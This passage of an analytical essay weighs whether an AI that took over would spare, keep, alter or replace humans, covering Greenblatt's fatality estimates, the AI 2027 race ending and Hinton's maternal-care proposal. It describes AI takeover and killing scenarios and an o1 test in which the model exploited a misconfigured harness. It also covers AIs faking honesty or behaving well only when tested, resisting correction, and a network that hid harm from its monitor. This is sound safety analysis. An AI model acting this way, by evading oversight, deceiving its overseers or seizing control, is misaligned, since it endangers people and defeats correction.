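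The argument assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that customers pay for systems that persist with hard problems, so a company whose AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel would regard it as a failure and build another. As an example of such persistence, he cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the software it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, launched a new copy of the target, and had that copy hand over the answer. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. These points don't prove that every AI would want a Dyson sphere, but one would be enough if no other AI stopped it.

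Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong objected to the choice of billionaire. Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77, so anyone who expected him to give a little to the less fortunate would have been right. Humans would also be asking the AI to let them keep something they already had, which most people find harder to refuse than a request for a gift.

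Others took Yudkowsky's side. One imagined a future AI explaining that if it left humans an Earth, every earlier generation of AI would want one too, and that humans had done little to preserve the Neanderthals. Another pointed out that keeping humans alive could become more expensive. If an AI were dismantling the Earth, air, food and shelter would become expensive manufactured goods, and an AI willing to pay $1 for your life would not pay for your place in a space habitat.

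Yudkowsky refutes the argument he set out to refute, since an AI would not spare humanity merely because doing so took few resources. But Christiano had already granted that the AI must want humans to live, and had claimed only that it need not want this very much. Yudkowsky's own figures suggest how weak that desire could be. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing people's food takes considerably more.

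### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt tried to turn these considerations into a forecast in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows his working, so readers can see where the disagreement lies.

He assumes an AI takeover and asks what happens to the people alive at the time. He counts it as death if an AI rewires someone's brain without consent so that they become a very different person, but not if it copies their mind into a computer and they would accept this on reflection. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

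Industrial expansion is the cause of death most relevant to the argument that sparing humanity would take few resources. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that it would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent this. He also agrees with Christiano that prevention would take few resources. It would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and use well under a billionth of their eventual resources. Keeping people only as computer copies might use a trillionth.

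He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them for it. But he gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered, or competing so fiercely that none could slow down, or they might fail to act on the motive, as people and organisations often do with very small priorities. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the AIs have a slight motive and that it is enough to keep humans alive.

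Greenblatt is then a little more hopeful, giving a 30% chance that the AIs would care quite a lot about human survival and saying that some might not want to industrialize rapidly at all. His other two causes of death are the violence of the takeover itself and the possibility that the AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. His estimates are as follows.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
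|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself | Anywhere from almost nobody to most people; about 25% of people on average | 5% |
| A wish to kill or drastically change people | 8% | 4% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industry has not already caused extinction. Together the three causes give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore

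$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

This is an average over very different futures, and half the population need not die in any of them.

An AI that cared only slightly about humans would not prevent most of the deaths during the takeover. It would give up a billionth of its resources to save humanity, but only an AI that cared a great deal would accept a 1% greater risk of losing the war to do so.

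The result depends heavily on the 85% chance assigned to slight care. One reader who followed the same reasoning could not put that chance above 10–15%, arguing that developers who fail so badly that an AI takes over are unlikely to have succeeded in the delicate task of making it care about humans in the right way. If we use 12% instead of 85% in Greenblatt's calculation, slight care saves people from industrial expansion only about 10% of the time. Neither estimate rests on data. Greenblatt has also lowered his estimate of the chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99% of people, from 50% in an earlier comment on Soares's post to about 20%.

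On Greenblatt's figures, the chance of a caretaker outcome after an AI takeover must be lower than the 75% chance of avoiding extinction, because people could survive without being well cared for. He notes that an AI with only a slight motive to spare people might boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter. He also allows that some survivors could meet fates as bad as death or worse.

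### Levin's objection to the middle ground

John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt with his own forecast, thinks a superintelligence would kill either very few people or nearly all of them. His figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and futures in which the AI keeps a tiny remnant of humanity in zoo-like conditions.

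Levin says this implies about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. One can recover that number by treating the 63% as futures without a takeover and supposing that half the people die in the middle group:

$$\frac{0.29 + 0.5 \times 0.08}{0.29 + 0.08} \approx 0.89$$

He doubts that people would wait quietly while an AI's industry boiled the oceans. They would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids also tend to keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board. Finally, he expects a rogue AI to be erratic, as today's misbehaving models often are, so he puts less trust in calculations of what a perfectly rational AI would give up to spare humans.

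The point about resistance is a good objection to any scenario in which humans die slowly as a side effect. It is weaker if the AI is powerful enough to contain people with as few resources as Christiano and Shulman suppose, because it would then have no need to exterminate them. The airliner comparison illustrates a two-sided pattern but gives little reason to expect one here.

The ranking of outcomes can also depend on how many people survive. Levin's zoo is Tegmark's zookeeper scenario with a very small population, and he groups it with extinction because nearly everyone now alive would be dead. Someone who cared mainly about the survival of the species would rank the zoo above extinction.

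### Could someone pay the AI to spare humans?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them if it gained something by doing so, such as through trade. The standard reply is that humans don't trade with ants because humans are so much more powerful, and an AI would have no more reason to trade with humans. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that the difference in power is not why humans don't trade with ants.

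Grace points out that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as clearing pipes, chasing off other insects and mending small cracks. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. People don't hire ants because there is no way to tell them what to do or promise to pay them. Even "leave the house and we won't kill you" would be a worthwhile bargain if ants could understand it. The comparison between ants and humans fails in the most important respect, because an AI will be able to talk to humans.

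But Grace also notes, in the pessimists' favour, that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AI may at some point do everything humans do. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, perhaps even after AI is very powerful. Once those uses run out, trade no longer protects humans, just as it wouldn't protect the Culture's people from Minds with a better use for their resources. Yudkowsky makes the same point with horses, which were sent to the glue factory once their work was worth less than their hay. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner.

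An AI that expected to meet alien civilisations might store scans of human brains in case one of them wanted to buy the scans and give those people somewhere to live. Soares finds this plausible but objects to calling it survival, because the AI would have killed everyone first. Other readers suggested that an AI might spare its creators to show future alien partners that it could be trusted. But those partners might think no worse of an AI for exploiting creatures that had never been able to enforce a bargain with it.

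A stranger proposal involves what philosophers call acausal trade. Two agents who can never communicate may still be able to predict each other's decisions, so each could do something the other wants on condition that the other does the same. In a related idea, an AI might treat its own kindness as evidence that similar minds elsewhere were being kind to things it valued. Greenblatt and Christiano both give this kind of reasoning some weight, though Soares has called the second idea "mumbojumbo".

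Soares explained his doubts about the first in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). His example is an AI that wants only paperclips. It will honour a bargain with its developers only if doing so gets it more paperclips, and for that, their decision to release it must have depended on whether it would later keep its word. Developers who can't tell what it intends, and who release it because they think there is a fair chance that it will be generous, would also have released an AI that planned to betray them. The AI therefore loses nothing by betraying them.

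Soares doubts that benevolent civilisations elsewhere would help much either. They could create happy lives with fewer resources where a friendly AI is already in charge than by bribing a hostile one. They would also need a reason to use those resources on humans rather than on something else. He concedes that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier still. But he thinks a superintelligence with a star at stake could become almost perfectly certain that nobody had been in a position to bargain with it.

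David Matolcsi replied in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that Soares had rebutted the weaker versions of the argument but missed the best one. In his scenario, humans succeed in aligning AI in some worlds and fail in others. Those who succeed could later run many realistic simulations of a society about to build superintelligence. If an AI takes over in a simulation and binds itself never to harm the humans in it, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. If it harms them, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to run on.

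Now consider an AI that has just taken over and can't tell whether its world is real. Let $p$ be the probability that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares the Earth, it gains ten planets with probability $p$ and gives up one with probability $1-p$. For an AI that values each planet equally, this is a good deal when

$$10p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{11}$$

The simulators can increase $p$ by running more simulations, and they can also increase the reward.

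In the comments on his post, Soares had raised three objections to a similar idea, and Matolcsi answers each. The first was that worlds in which humans succeed might be extremely rare. Matolcsi replies that the relevant chance of success is that of civilisations roughly like ours, which need not be in our present position. The second was that the survivors would not know what each hostile AI wanted. Matolcsi replies that they could observe this, because they would be running the AI in a simulation. The third was that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for other things. Matolcsi replies that some people would gladly give planets up, and he promises to do so himself if he gets the chance.

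Delay would increase the reward needed, because the loss would be far more than ten planets. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If aliens are expanding towards the Earth, the loss might be as much as a hundred-millionth. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to bring the reward to a ten-millionth of humanity's resources.

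The life he asks for is better than a pet's. The AI would leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years and intervene only to stop them from wiping themselves out, which makes it a more protective version of Tegmark's gatekeeper. But he admits that the AI might dismiss the idea, or might imagine so many kinds of simulator that it ignored them all. It might want things so terrible that no decent civilisation could give it ten planets to do them on. The bargain also wouldn't stop an AI from killing millions of people while rushing to seize power.

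These arguments give a reason to think an indifferent AI might not kill everyone, but much less reason to expect that humans would live comfortably, because the AI would be keeping them for a buyer or judge whose wishes it could only guess.

### Nesov's case that disempowerment is the default

Vladimir Nesov, a longtime LessWrong contributor, goes further than Greenblatt. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that if AI development continues on its present course, a likely result is that humans survive and live very well but permanently lose control over almost everything.

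He begins with why humans treat other species badly. Today, species tend to die out because protecting them is expensive or hard to coordinate, or because they do damage people don't want to tolerate. Farm animals suffer because people get something from them, and the suffering is a side effect of getting it cheaply. Neither reason would apply to a fully developed superintelligence. It could protect humans using almost none of its resources, and since it would have no use for them, it would gain nothing from keeping them in poor conditions.

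Nesov then argues that if an AI kept humans at all, it would probably keep them well. Good medicine, skilled administration and safe surroundings are expensive for people because expertise is scarce. A superintelligence would have all the expertise it needed and be limited only by matter and computing power. Once it had set aside some of these for humans, giving them an excellent life within that allowance would take few extra resources. But it would not increase the allowance. Humans would get a tiny share of the cosmic endowment, and none of them could ever grow into a mind as powerful as those in charge.

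All of this depends on the AI caring slightly about humans, as Nesov says. He thinks that training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might be enough to produce this concern. He compares it to how people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most would not want it to die out or suffer if they could prevent this safely and with very few resources. The AIs would also have to stop their values from drifting so that this concern lasted indefinitely.

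One commenter called the balance very fragile, because humans would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would share real power with it if it valued them slightly more. The range seems wider than this on Christiano's numbers, since any degree of concern between about a billionth and, say, a hundredth of the AI's resources would keep people alive without giving them much influence. Another commenter replied that humanity's treatment of indigenous peoples and extinct species is a poor model for an AI to learn from. That is fair, although people also put real effort into saving endangered animals, and an AI that spent the same fraction of its resources on humans would be spending more than enough to keep them alive.

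Impatience is a more serious problem. An AI that wanted to start its industry on Earth immediately might not wait for eight billion people to get out of the way. Nesov accepts this, and suggests that a very stingy AI might let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He would still say that the "future of humanity" had survived, because he uses the phrase for whatever descends from our civilisation, even if it includes no one now alive. A reader who wants to know whether their children will live would not count this as the caretaker outcome.

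Nesov doesn't recommend the future he predicts. He thinks humanity could have far more if it waited, even for a thousand years, before building a rival for the universe's resources, and he supports a lasting pause on AI development. He also thinks the transition is dangerous, because AIs that didn't yet have an overwhelming advantage could cause a catastrophe while competing for control.

His comparison with farm animals leaves out pets. Few people need a bulldog for anything, yet breeders reshaped bulldogs because they liked flat faces. An AI might likewise have no practical use for humans and plenty of resources to spend on them, and still prefer them to be different.

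## An AI that keeps altered humans or substitutes

An AI that liked people the way breeders like bulldogs could change them, all at once or over generations, until they suited it better. Or it could make something it liked more and stop keeping people. Either way, it would be fond of something human-like, and the humans now alive might not benefit.

Christiano and Greenblatt mostly asked how much an AI would have to care. If it cares about the wrong thing, caring more will only lead it to put more resources into making that thing. Soares therefore took little comfort in the idea of an AI being slightly fond of people, because it might act on that fondness by making an optimised facsimile of them.

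The facsimile has an advantage because evolution didn't shape people to please an AI. Suppose the AI gets value $v$ from keeping one person and uses resources $c$ to do it, while a facsimile gives it value $v'$ for resources $c'$. If nothing else matters to it, it will switch to facsimiles whenever

$$\frac{v'}{c'} > \frac{v}{c}$$

A person sleeps for a third of the day and spends much of the rest on things the AI may not care about. An AI that is far better at design than evolution could probably make a being that spends more of its time on things the AI does care about.

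### From wolves to dogs

Dogs descend from wolves that began living with people at least 14,000 years ago. Researchers disagree about how this started. Wolves may have scavenged around camps, or people may have raised captured pups. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a newsletter essay, describes the ruthless selection against aggression that has followed, in which owners kill a dog that attacks a person or at least don't let it breed. People also bred dogs for work such as herding and guarding, and later for their looks.

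Judged by survival and comfort alone, domestication left dogs much better off than wolves. There are several hundred million dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves, which humans exterminated across much of their range. A well-kept dog also has food, warmth and veterinary care.

Dogs lost control over their own reproduction, which the Human Progress essay treats as the defining feature of domestication. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Whoever controls reproduction also decides what the descendants will be like. Dogs have smaller brains than wolves of the same size. A corgi's short legs come from an inherited form of dwarfism that breeders chose to keep. Vets deliver most bulldog litters by caesarean section, so the breed could hardly continue without its owners.

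Wolves became corgis over many generations. Each litter looked much like its parents, and nobody at the start planned to produce a corgi. An AI could change humanity in the same way, without altering any living person, by influencing who has children. Tegmark's benevolent dictator already controls the size of the population, so it would need only a little more power to do this. With genetic engineering, it could make the same change in one generation instead of hundreds.

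It is hard to say who would have been wronged. A healthy corgi probably enjoys its life, and it wouldn't exist without breeders. But a corgi's contentment gives a wolf no reason to want corgis as descendants, and humans deciding whether to accept a caretaker are in the wolf's position.

### The ending of AI 2027

The best-known picture of humans bred this way comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. In the "race" ending, which the authors found more plausible than the scenario's other ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its developers. Agent-4 then designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of 2027, humans have lost any realistic chance of controlling their future.

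The race ending of *AI 2027* at first resembles a caretaker outcome. By 2029 most diseases have cures, nobody is poor, and people without work receive a luxurious basic income. Life is so good that people don't notice the AI taking control. But in mid-2030 the AI, now a merger of the American and Chinese systems, finds that people are in the way of its factories. It kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

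The human-like creatures come later. They are bioengineered and are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like an office all day, look at readouts of what the AI is doing, and excitedly approve of it all. AI 2027 explains only that this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Earlier in the story, however, Agent-4's predecessor learns in training to impress and flatter people. An AI that learned to seek approval from office workers might well still want it after they were dead, and the creatures could give it more consistently than real people, who never approved of everything.

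A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research expected much the same. He thought that if an AI took over and still had some aim involving humans, there was a 99% chance the result would be crude simulated humans praising its work around the clock. He admitted that he had made the number up.

The killing is the less convincing part of the story. An AI that wanted approving humans could have altered the living ones, or left them alone and made the creatures as well, with very few extra resources. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, has since said that he is less sure about the deaths than the ending suggests. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and said that many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Like Christiano, he thinks the AI could spare people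 using few resources, for example by moving everybody to Antarctica. But he also mentioned that an AI might find human bodies a nuisance, kill the people and keep scans of their brains.

Lifland recalled giving the particular goals they wrote for the AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right, and the corgi creatures are an even more specific guess. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo has also pushed back his forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median date moved from 2028 in April 2025 to 2030 that November.

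Kokotajlo and Lifland also helped with an alternative scenario by Steven Veld, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), in which humans survive unaltered. Two misaligned AIs care little about the Earth and agree to leave it alone in return for three-quarters of space. They make this bargain only because a third AI, which is aligned with its developers, is strong enough to threaten them.

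### Horses and better horses

Replacement doesn't require breeding. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. They say the same fate would be the worst thing that had ever happened to humans.

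The figure holds up, at least for American farms. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, counted almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Numbers fell by 44% from 1920 to 1940, by 46% in the next decade and by 57% in the eight years after that, which leaves

$$0.56 \times 0.54 \times 0.43 \approx 0.13$$

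of the original number, a fall of about 87%. Mules make up part of this. For horses alone, a newspaper item of 1944, *Horses*, dates the start of the decline to 1915, when farms had 21.4 million. The farm census of 2012, which Stable Management reports, found 3.6 million horses and ponies, or 83% fewer. That census leaves out horses that people keep away from farms, so the fall in all horses up to the present is probably smaller.

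Csorba also recorded the slaughter of many of the animals people no longer needed. In 1940, the number that inspected plants slaughtered for animal food equalled 6% of that year's drop in the farm population. By 1956 it was 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

The rest of the decline needn't have involved much killing, since a farmer who bought a tractor could let an old horse die and not replace it. An AI that discouraged births could similarly shrink the human population by 80% in a few generations without any early deaths. A forecast that counted only deaths would not include this decline.

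Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine artificial horses shaped roughly like real ones, but cheaper, easier and more fun to ride, and more loving. They argue that if these had been on sale, the decline in horses would have been even steeper. Tractors and cars took over horses' work, but people still kept some horses for pleasure. Artificial horses would compete for that role too. Similarly, an AI might keep humans because it enjoyed their company, even after they stopped being useful, and then replace them with something whose company it enjoyed more.

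Not every owner would switch. Even in 1956, according to Csorba, about 15% of the horses and mules on farms did no farm work or were kept only for riding. Someone who loves a particular mare won't swap her for a machine with a nicer temperament. But the mare will die within about thirty years, and by then the owner's children may prefer the machine. This attachment therefore protects the horses alive now much better than it protects horses in general.

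### Why alteration can count as death

A count of bodies would show no deaths in a world where an AI had rewired eight billion people to adore it. Greenblatt therefore counts rewiring without consent as death when it makes someone a very different person, for instance by changing their wants so much that they act in quite different ways. He also counts any other alteration without informed consent that the person would consider about as bad as dying.

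The reasoning is that people who hope to survive want someone to be there next year who remembers their life and still cares about roughly the same things. If the AI removes most of those memories and concerns, keeping the same body makes little difference to the person.

Consent matters because people often choose to change a great deal, for example through religion or education. Greenblatt would not call it extinction if humans freely turned themselves into something very inhuman. But the people whose brain scans are stored in *AI 2027* never agreed to be scanned, and nobody has run the copies, so by his definition those people are dead.

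One could object that the boundary is vague. People change enormously between fifteen and fifty without anyone thinking they have died, and an AI could alter them in steps small enough to look like growing up. Selective breeding falls outside the definition altogether. If an AI chose which humans had children for a thousand years, no individual would be altered, yet the people at the end might differ from us as much as a corgi differs from a wolf. Anyone who thinks that would be a disaster needs a reason other than deaths, such as humanity losing its say over what it becomes.

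### Could an AI care about particular people?

Christiano hopes for an AI that is kind to whoever happens to exist, a hope he also defended in a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Such an AI would not accept facsimiles as a substitute for existing people, because making them does nothing for the people who wanted to stay alive.

A more calculating mind might ask why it should favour existing humans over better ones it could make. Christiano doubted that humans would give up their concern for existing creatures for this reason, however long they thought about it. He is probably right about most humans, since few dog owners would exchange an old dog for a healthier and friendlier one. Whether an AI would feel the same is much less certain. Dog owners are also a mixed precedent, because they love their dogs as individuals but neuter them and choose the next puppy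 from a breeder.

Fondness alone wouldn't stop an AI from altering people. The AI would have to care about what they want *now*. If it cared only that people's wishes came true, it could change the wishes. The creatures in the office would meet that standard, since they have everything they could wish for.

### Humans as the breeders

The Human Progress essay argues that AI will be dangerous if it evolves by blind competition, which favours selfishness, but that humans currently breed AI much as they breed domestic animals. Developers, customers and regulators decide which systems survive, and they mostly want friendly ones. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges someone to leave a spouse, its developer rushes to train the behaviour out.

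The essay's ideal is an AI as willing to be switched off as the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* is to be eaten. The cow comes to the table and recommends cuts of its own body. This ideal uncomfortably resembles the approving creatures of *AI 2027*. Both are the result of perfectly successful breeding, and they differ only in that humans would breed the AI, while an AI breeds the creatures.

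In practice, breeding has never made animals completely tame. According to the essay, dogs still bite and cattle still fight for their lives after thousands of years of domestication. People can live with an imperfectly tame dog because they are stronger than it is and can breed another, but they might not get a second try with a superintelligence.

Breeders also select only for traits they can observe. The essay quotes Darwin on this point, that "man can act only on external and visible characters", but the limit is a serious problem for its own argument. In *AI 2027*, the developers try to make Agent-4 honest, but outside a narrow range of claims they can check, their training can't distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty, so they end up selecting for both. Unlike a wolf pup chosen from its litter, a capable AI can also know that it is in training and behave accordingly.

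Buyers also value traits other than docility. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, whose view the essay disputes, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces amounts to natural selection. Buyers want systems that get results, and some will accept a less docile system if it gets more, much as some people breed dogs to fight.

The essay's reassurance also lasts only as long as humans control AI's reproduction, because that is how the essay defines domestication. It gives the example of GPT-4, now long outdated, which was not producing GPT-5 by itself. In the *AI 2027* race ending, humans lose that control when Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4, while the company believes it is still in control.

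Even successful selection could produce the wrong kind of fondness. People reward an AI when they like what it does, so they may get one that wants to be liked. It would be pleasant to deal with as long as it needed real people's approval, but it would have no use for them once it could make its own admirers.

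## Hinton's proposal to give AI a mother's care

In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would keep looking after people once it became much more intelligent than they are. Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to build an AI that cares about people themselves and not just about their approval.

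### The mother and the baby

Egan reported the talk for CNN in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton said companies are wrong to think they can keep AI submissive, because a much smarter AI will find ways around any restraint. It might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He also expects any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, because both help with almost any other goal.

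If people can't restrain such an AI, its wishes will decide what happens to them. Hinton therefore looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and found only "a mother being controlled by her baby". In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he attributed this control to evolution, which made the mother unable to bear the sound of crying, gave her hormones that reward her for being nice to the baby, and made her genuinely care about it. Developers would have to instill such care deliberately, until the AI cared more about people than about itself. That is far more than the slight care that Christiano thought might be enough for survival.

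A baby has less power over its mother than the word "controlled" suggests. Crying gets it milk, but it doesn't choose what language it will grow up speaking. It has influence only because its mother cares, and only over the things she thinks it needs. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". His proposal is therefore a plan for a caretaker outcome, which he considers better than least bad. At Ai4 he called it "the only good outcome" and said that an AI that wasn't going to parent him would replace him.

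A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code and delete the instinct. Hinton told Zhao that it wouldn't want to. Most mothers would refuse an offer to switch off their distress at a baby's crying, because they know the baby would suffer. This is a good argument, but it applies to any goal. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would also refuse to let anyone correct that idea, for the same reason. Developers therefore have reason to hope that care will last if they get it right, but also to fear that a mistake will last.

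Hinton expects that "most" AIs would stay caring and that these could control a rogue one, since only a superintelligence can restrain another. That protects people only if the caring AIs are together stronger than the rogue ones.

### Hinton's statements in 2026

Hinton has repeated the idea throughout 2026 without changing its core. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* describes a talk in Toronto on 30 April. According to one of his slides, the AI should want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but in Toronto he argued that more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful. He called the maternal proposal "the best I can do here, so far", which makes it look more like a fallback than it did at Ai4.

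In October, Hinton presented the proposal at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports his warning that humanity will be "toast" if AI does not really care about people. Magdaleno's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that, the day after that interview appeared, he told the festival that people may not have much time left to intervene while they still understand these systems. He also described a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which an AI that notices it is being tested may behave well only until the test is over.

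This is a serious problem for Hinton's own proposal, because an AI that only pretended to care would pass too. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, Agent-4's training rewarded it for appearing honest.

### Hibbard and Sutskever

Hinton told Zhao that others had thought of this before him. One was Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose article *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001) proposed building machines that love people. Hibbard wanted to give machines emotions instead of laws. Developers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into a more powerful machine as its basic source of reward, so that it learned to do whatever made people happy.

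Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any person does, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. But if the machine's reward comes from whatever the recogniser accepts, it has a reason to produce the easiest thing that passes, even if it can tell that nobody is happy.

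Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, compared AI to a parent before Hinton did. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he wanted AI to look on people as parents look on their children. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described the broader aim of building AI that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient and may understand others with the same machinery it uses to understand itself.

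He acknowledged that most sentient beings may eventually be AIs, in which case humans would be a tiny fraction of those an impartial carer cared about. Unlike a mother, who is partial to her own child, a carer with trillions of AIs to look after might decide that the Earth's resources would do more good elsewhere.

### What "care" could mean

Hinton, Hibbard and Sutskever all speak of care or love, but either word can refer to a feeling, a trained disposition or a rule about outcomes. Developers would need different methods for each.

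If care is a feeling, the AI must have experiences, and developers would need to know which kinds of training produce concern and how to detect it, which nobody knows. Hinton believes that AI systems are already conscious, though he says most people disagree. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose criticism TechCentral.ie summarises, argues that a mother's care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate care, and it might stop doing so when its incentives changed. But feelings don't guarantee steady behaviour either, as child neglect shows. People's survival would depend on the care lasting, whether or not the AI feels anything.

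A trained disposition here means a stable tendency to look after people, including in situations that never came up in training. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that human mothers have the inborn instinct Hinton wants to copy, since research finds that many bond with their baby only over time. This counts against the word "instinct", but it may help the proposal, because a machine might also be able to learn what mothers learn.

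*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) suggests raising an AI model much like a child. Developers would choose the order of its training material and present it as first-person experience, so that values and knowledge developed together and the model could not function without its values. Hinton similarly thinks developers should be selective about training data, just as he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Neither proposal comes with evidence that the values would survive in a superintelligence.

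A rule about outcomes tells the AI which results to bring about or avoid. This is the easiest kind of care to write down, and Hibbard's happiness reward is an example. The developers need a correct definition of harm, a way for the AI to predict the results of its actions, and honest information about how people are doing. Williamson's humanoids had such a rule, but their definition of harm was wrong.

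### An experiment with a glass of water

When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he answered, "Not really." Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, quotes the exchange and then tries a version of the proposal in a simulated world small enough to check completely. In this version, the AI begins as the child, and a "mother" network trains it to care about other people and is then removed.

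The child network earns a reward for doing its own task. From time to time a simulated person asks for water and must get it within two steps. The water may be poisoned, in which case the network can spend a step replacing it. For each action $a$ in a situation $s$, let $C(s,a)$ be the lowest level of harm that the network can be sure of not exceeding if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. The action's acceptability is then

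$$g^*(s,a) = 1 - C(s,a)$$

Leaving someone thirsty scores 0.2 and poisoning someone scores 0. If any action scores at least 0.5, the network may choose only from those that do. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Continuing its own task harms nobody yet, but leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it, so that action scores 0.2 and the network must replace the water.

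This rule is a veto, and Balogh proves that a weaker rule would not be enough. If care only scales down the value of harmful actions, a large enough reward will outweigh it. Subtracting a fixed penalty works only when the network's possible gains are limited. If its own rewards can grow without limit, an AI that "cares more about us than itself" therefore needs more than a strong preference for human welfare.

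In one test, Balogh moved the network to a fuller world with new people and new kinds of action, then raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60. With the veto, the network poisoned nobody in any of five runs. In one run, however, it left people thirsty when it could have helped them, and the experiment as a whole missed the targets Balogh had registered in advance, two of which were badly chosen. Without the veto, the network was still poisoning people in three runs after a long period in the new world, even though it had correctly scored poisoning as unacceptable.

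In another experiment, Balogh gave the network a way to hide what it was doing, so that the report on the person always came back as "fine". A network that had learned from these reports hid its actions almost constantly. It caused 0.264 units of harm per step, about twenty-two times the unavoidable amount, while reported harm was zero. A network that learned from people's actual condition kept harm at the unavoidable level. This bears directly on Hibbard's idea because a smile is also a report, and a superintelligence would have many more ways to falsify it.

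The results don't extend far beyond this small world. The guarantees depend on a correct model of what each action does, and on nobody tampering with the veto. Hinton's most important claim is that a caring AI would choose to keep caring, and Balogh has no general result on that. The veto restrains the network from outside, which is closer to the approach Hinton expects to fail against a superintelligence.

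### Li and LeCun

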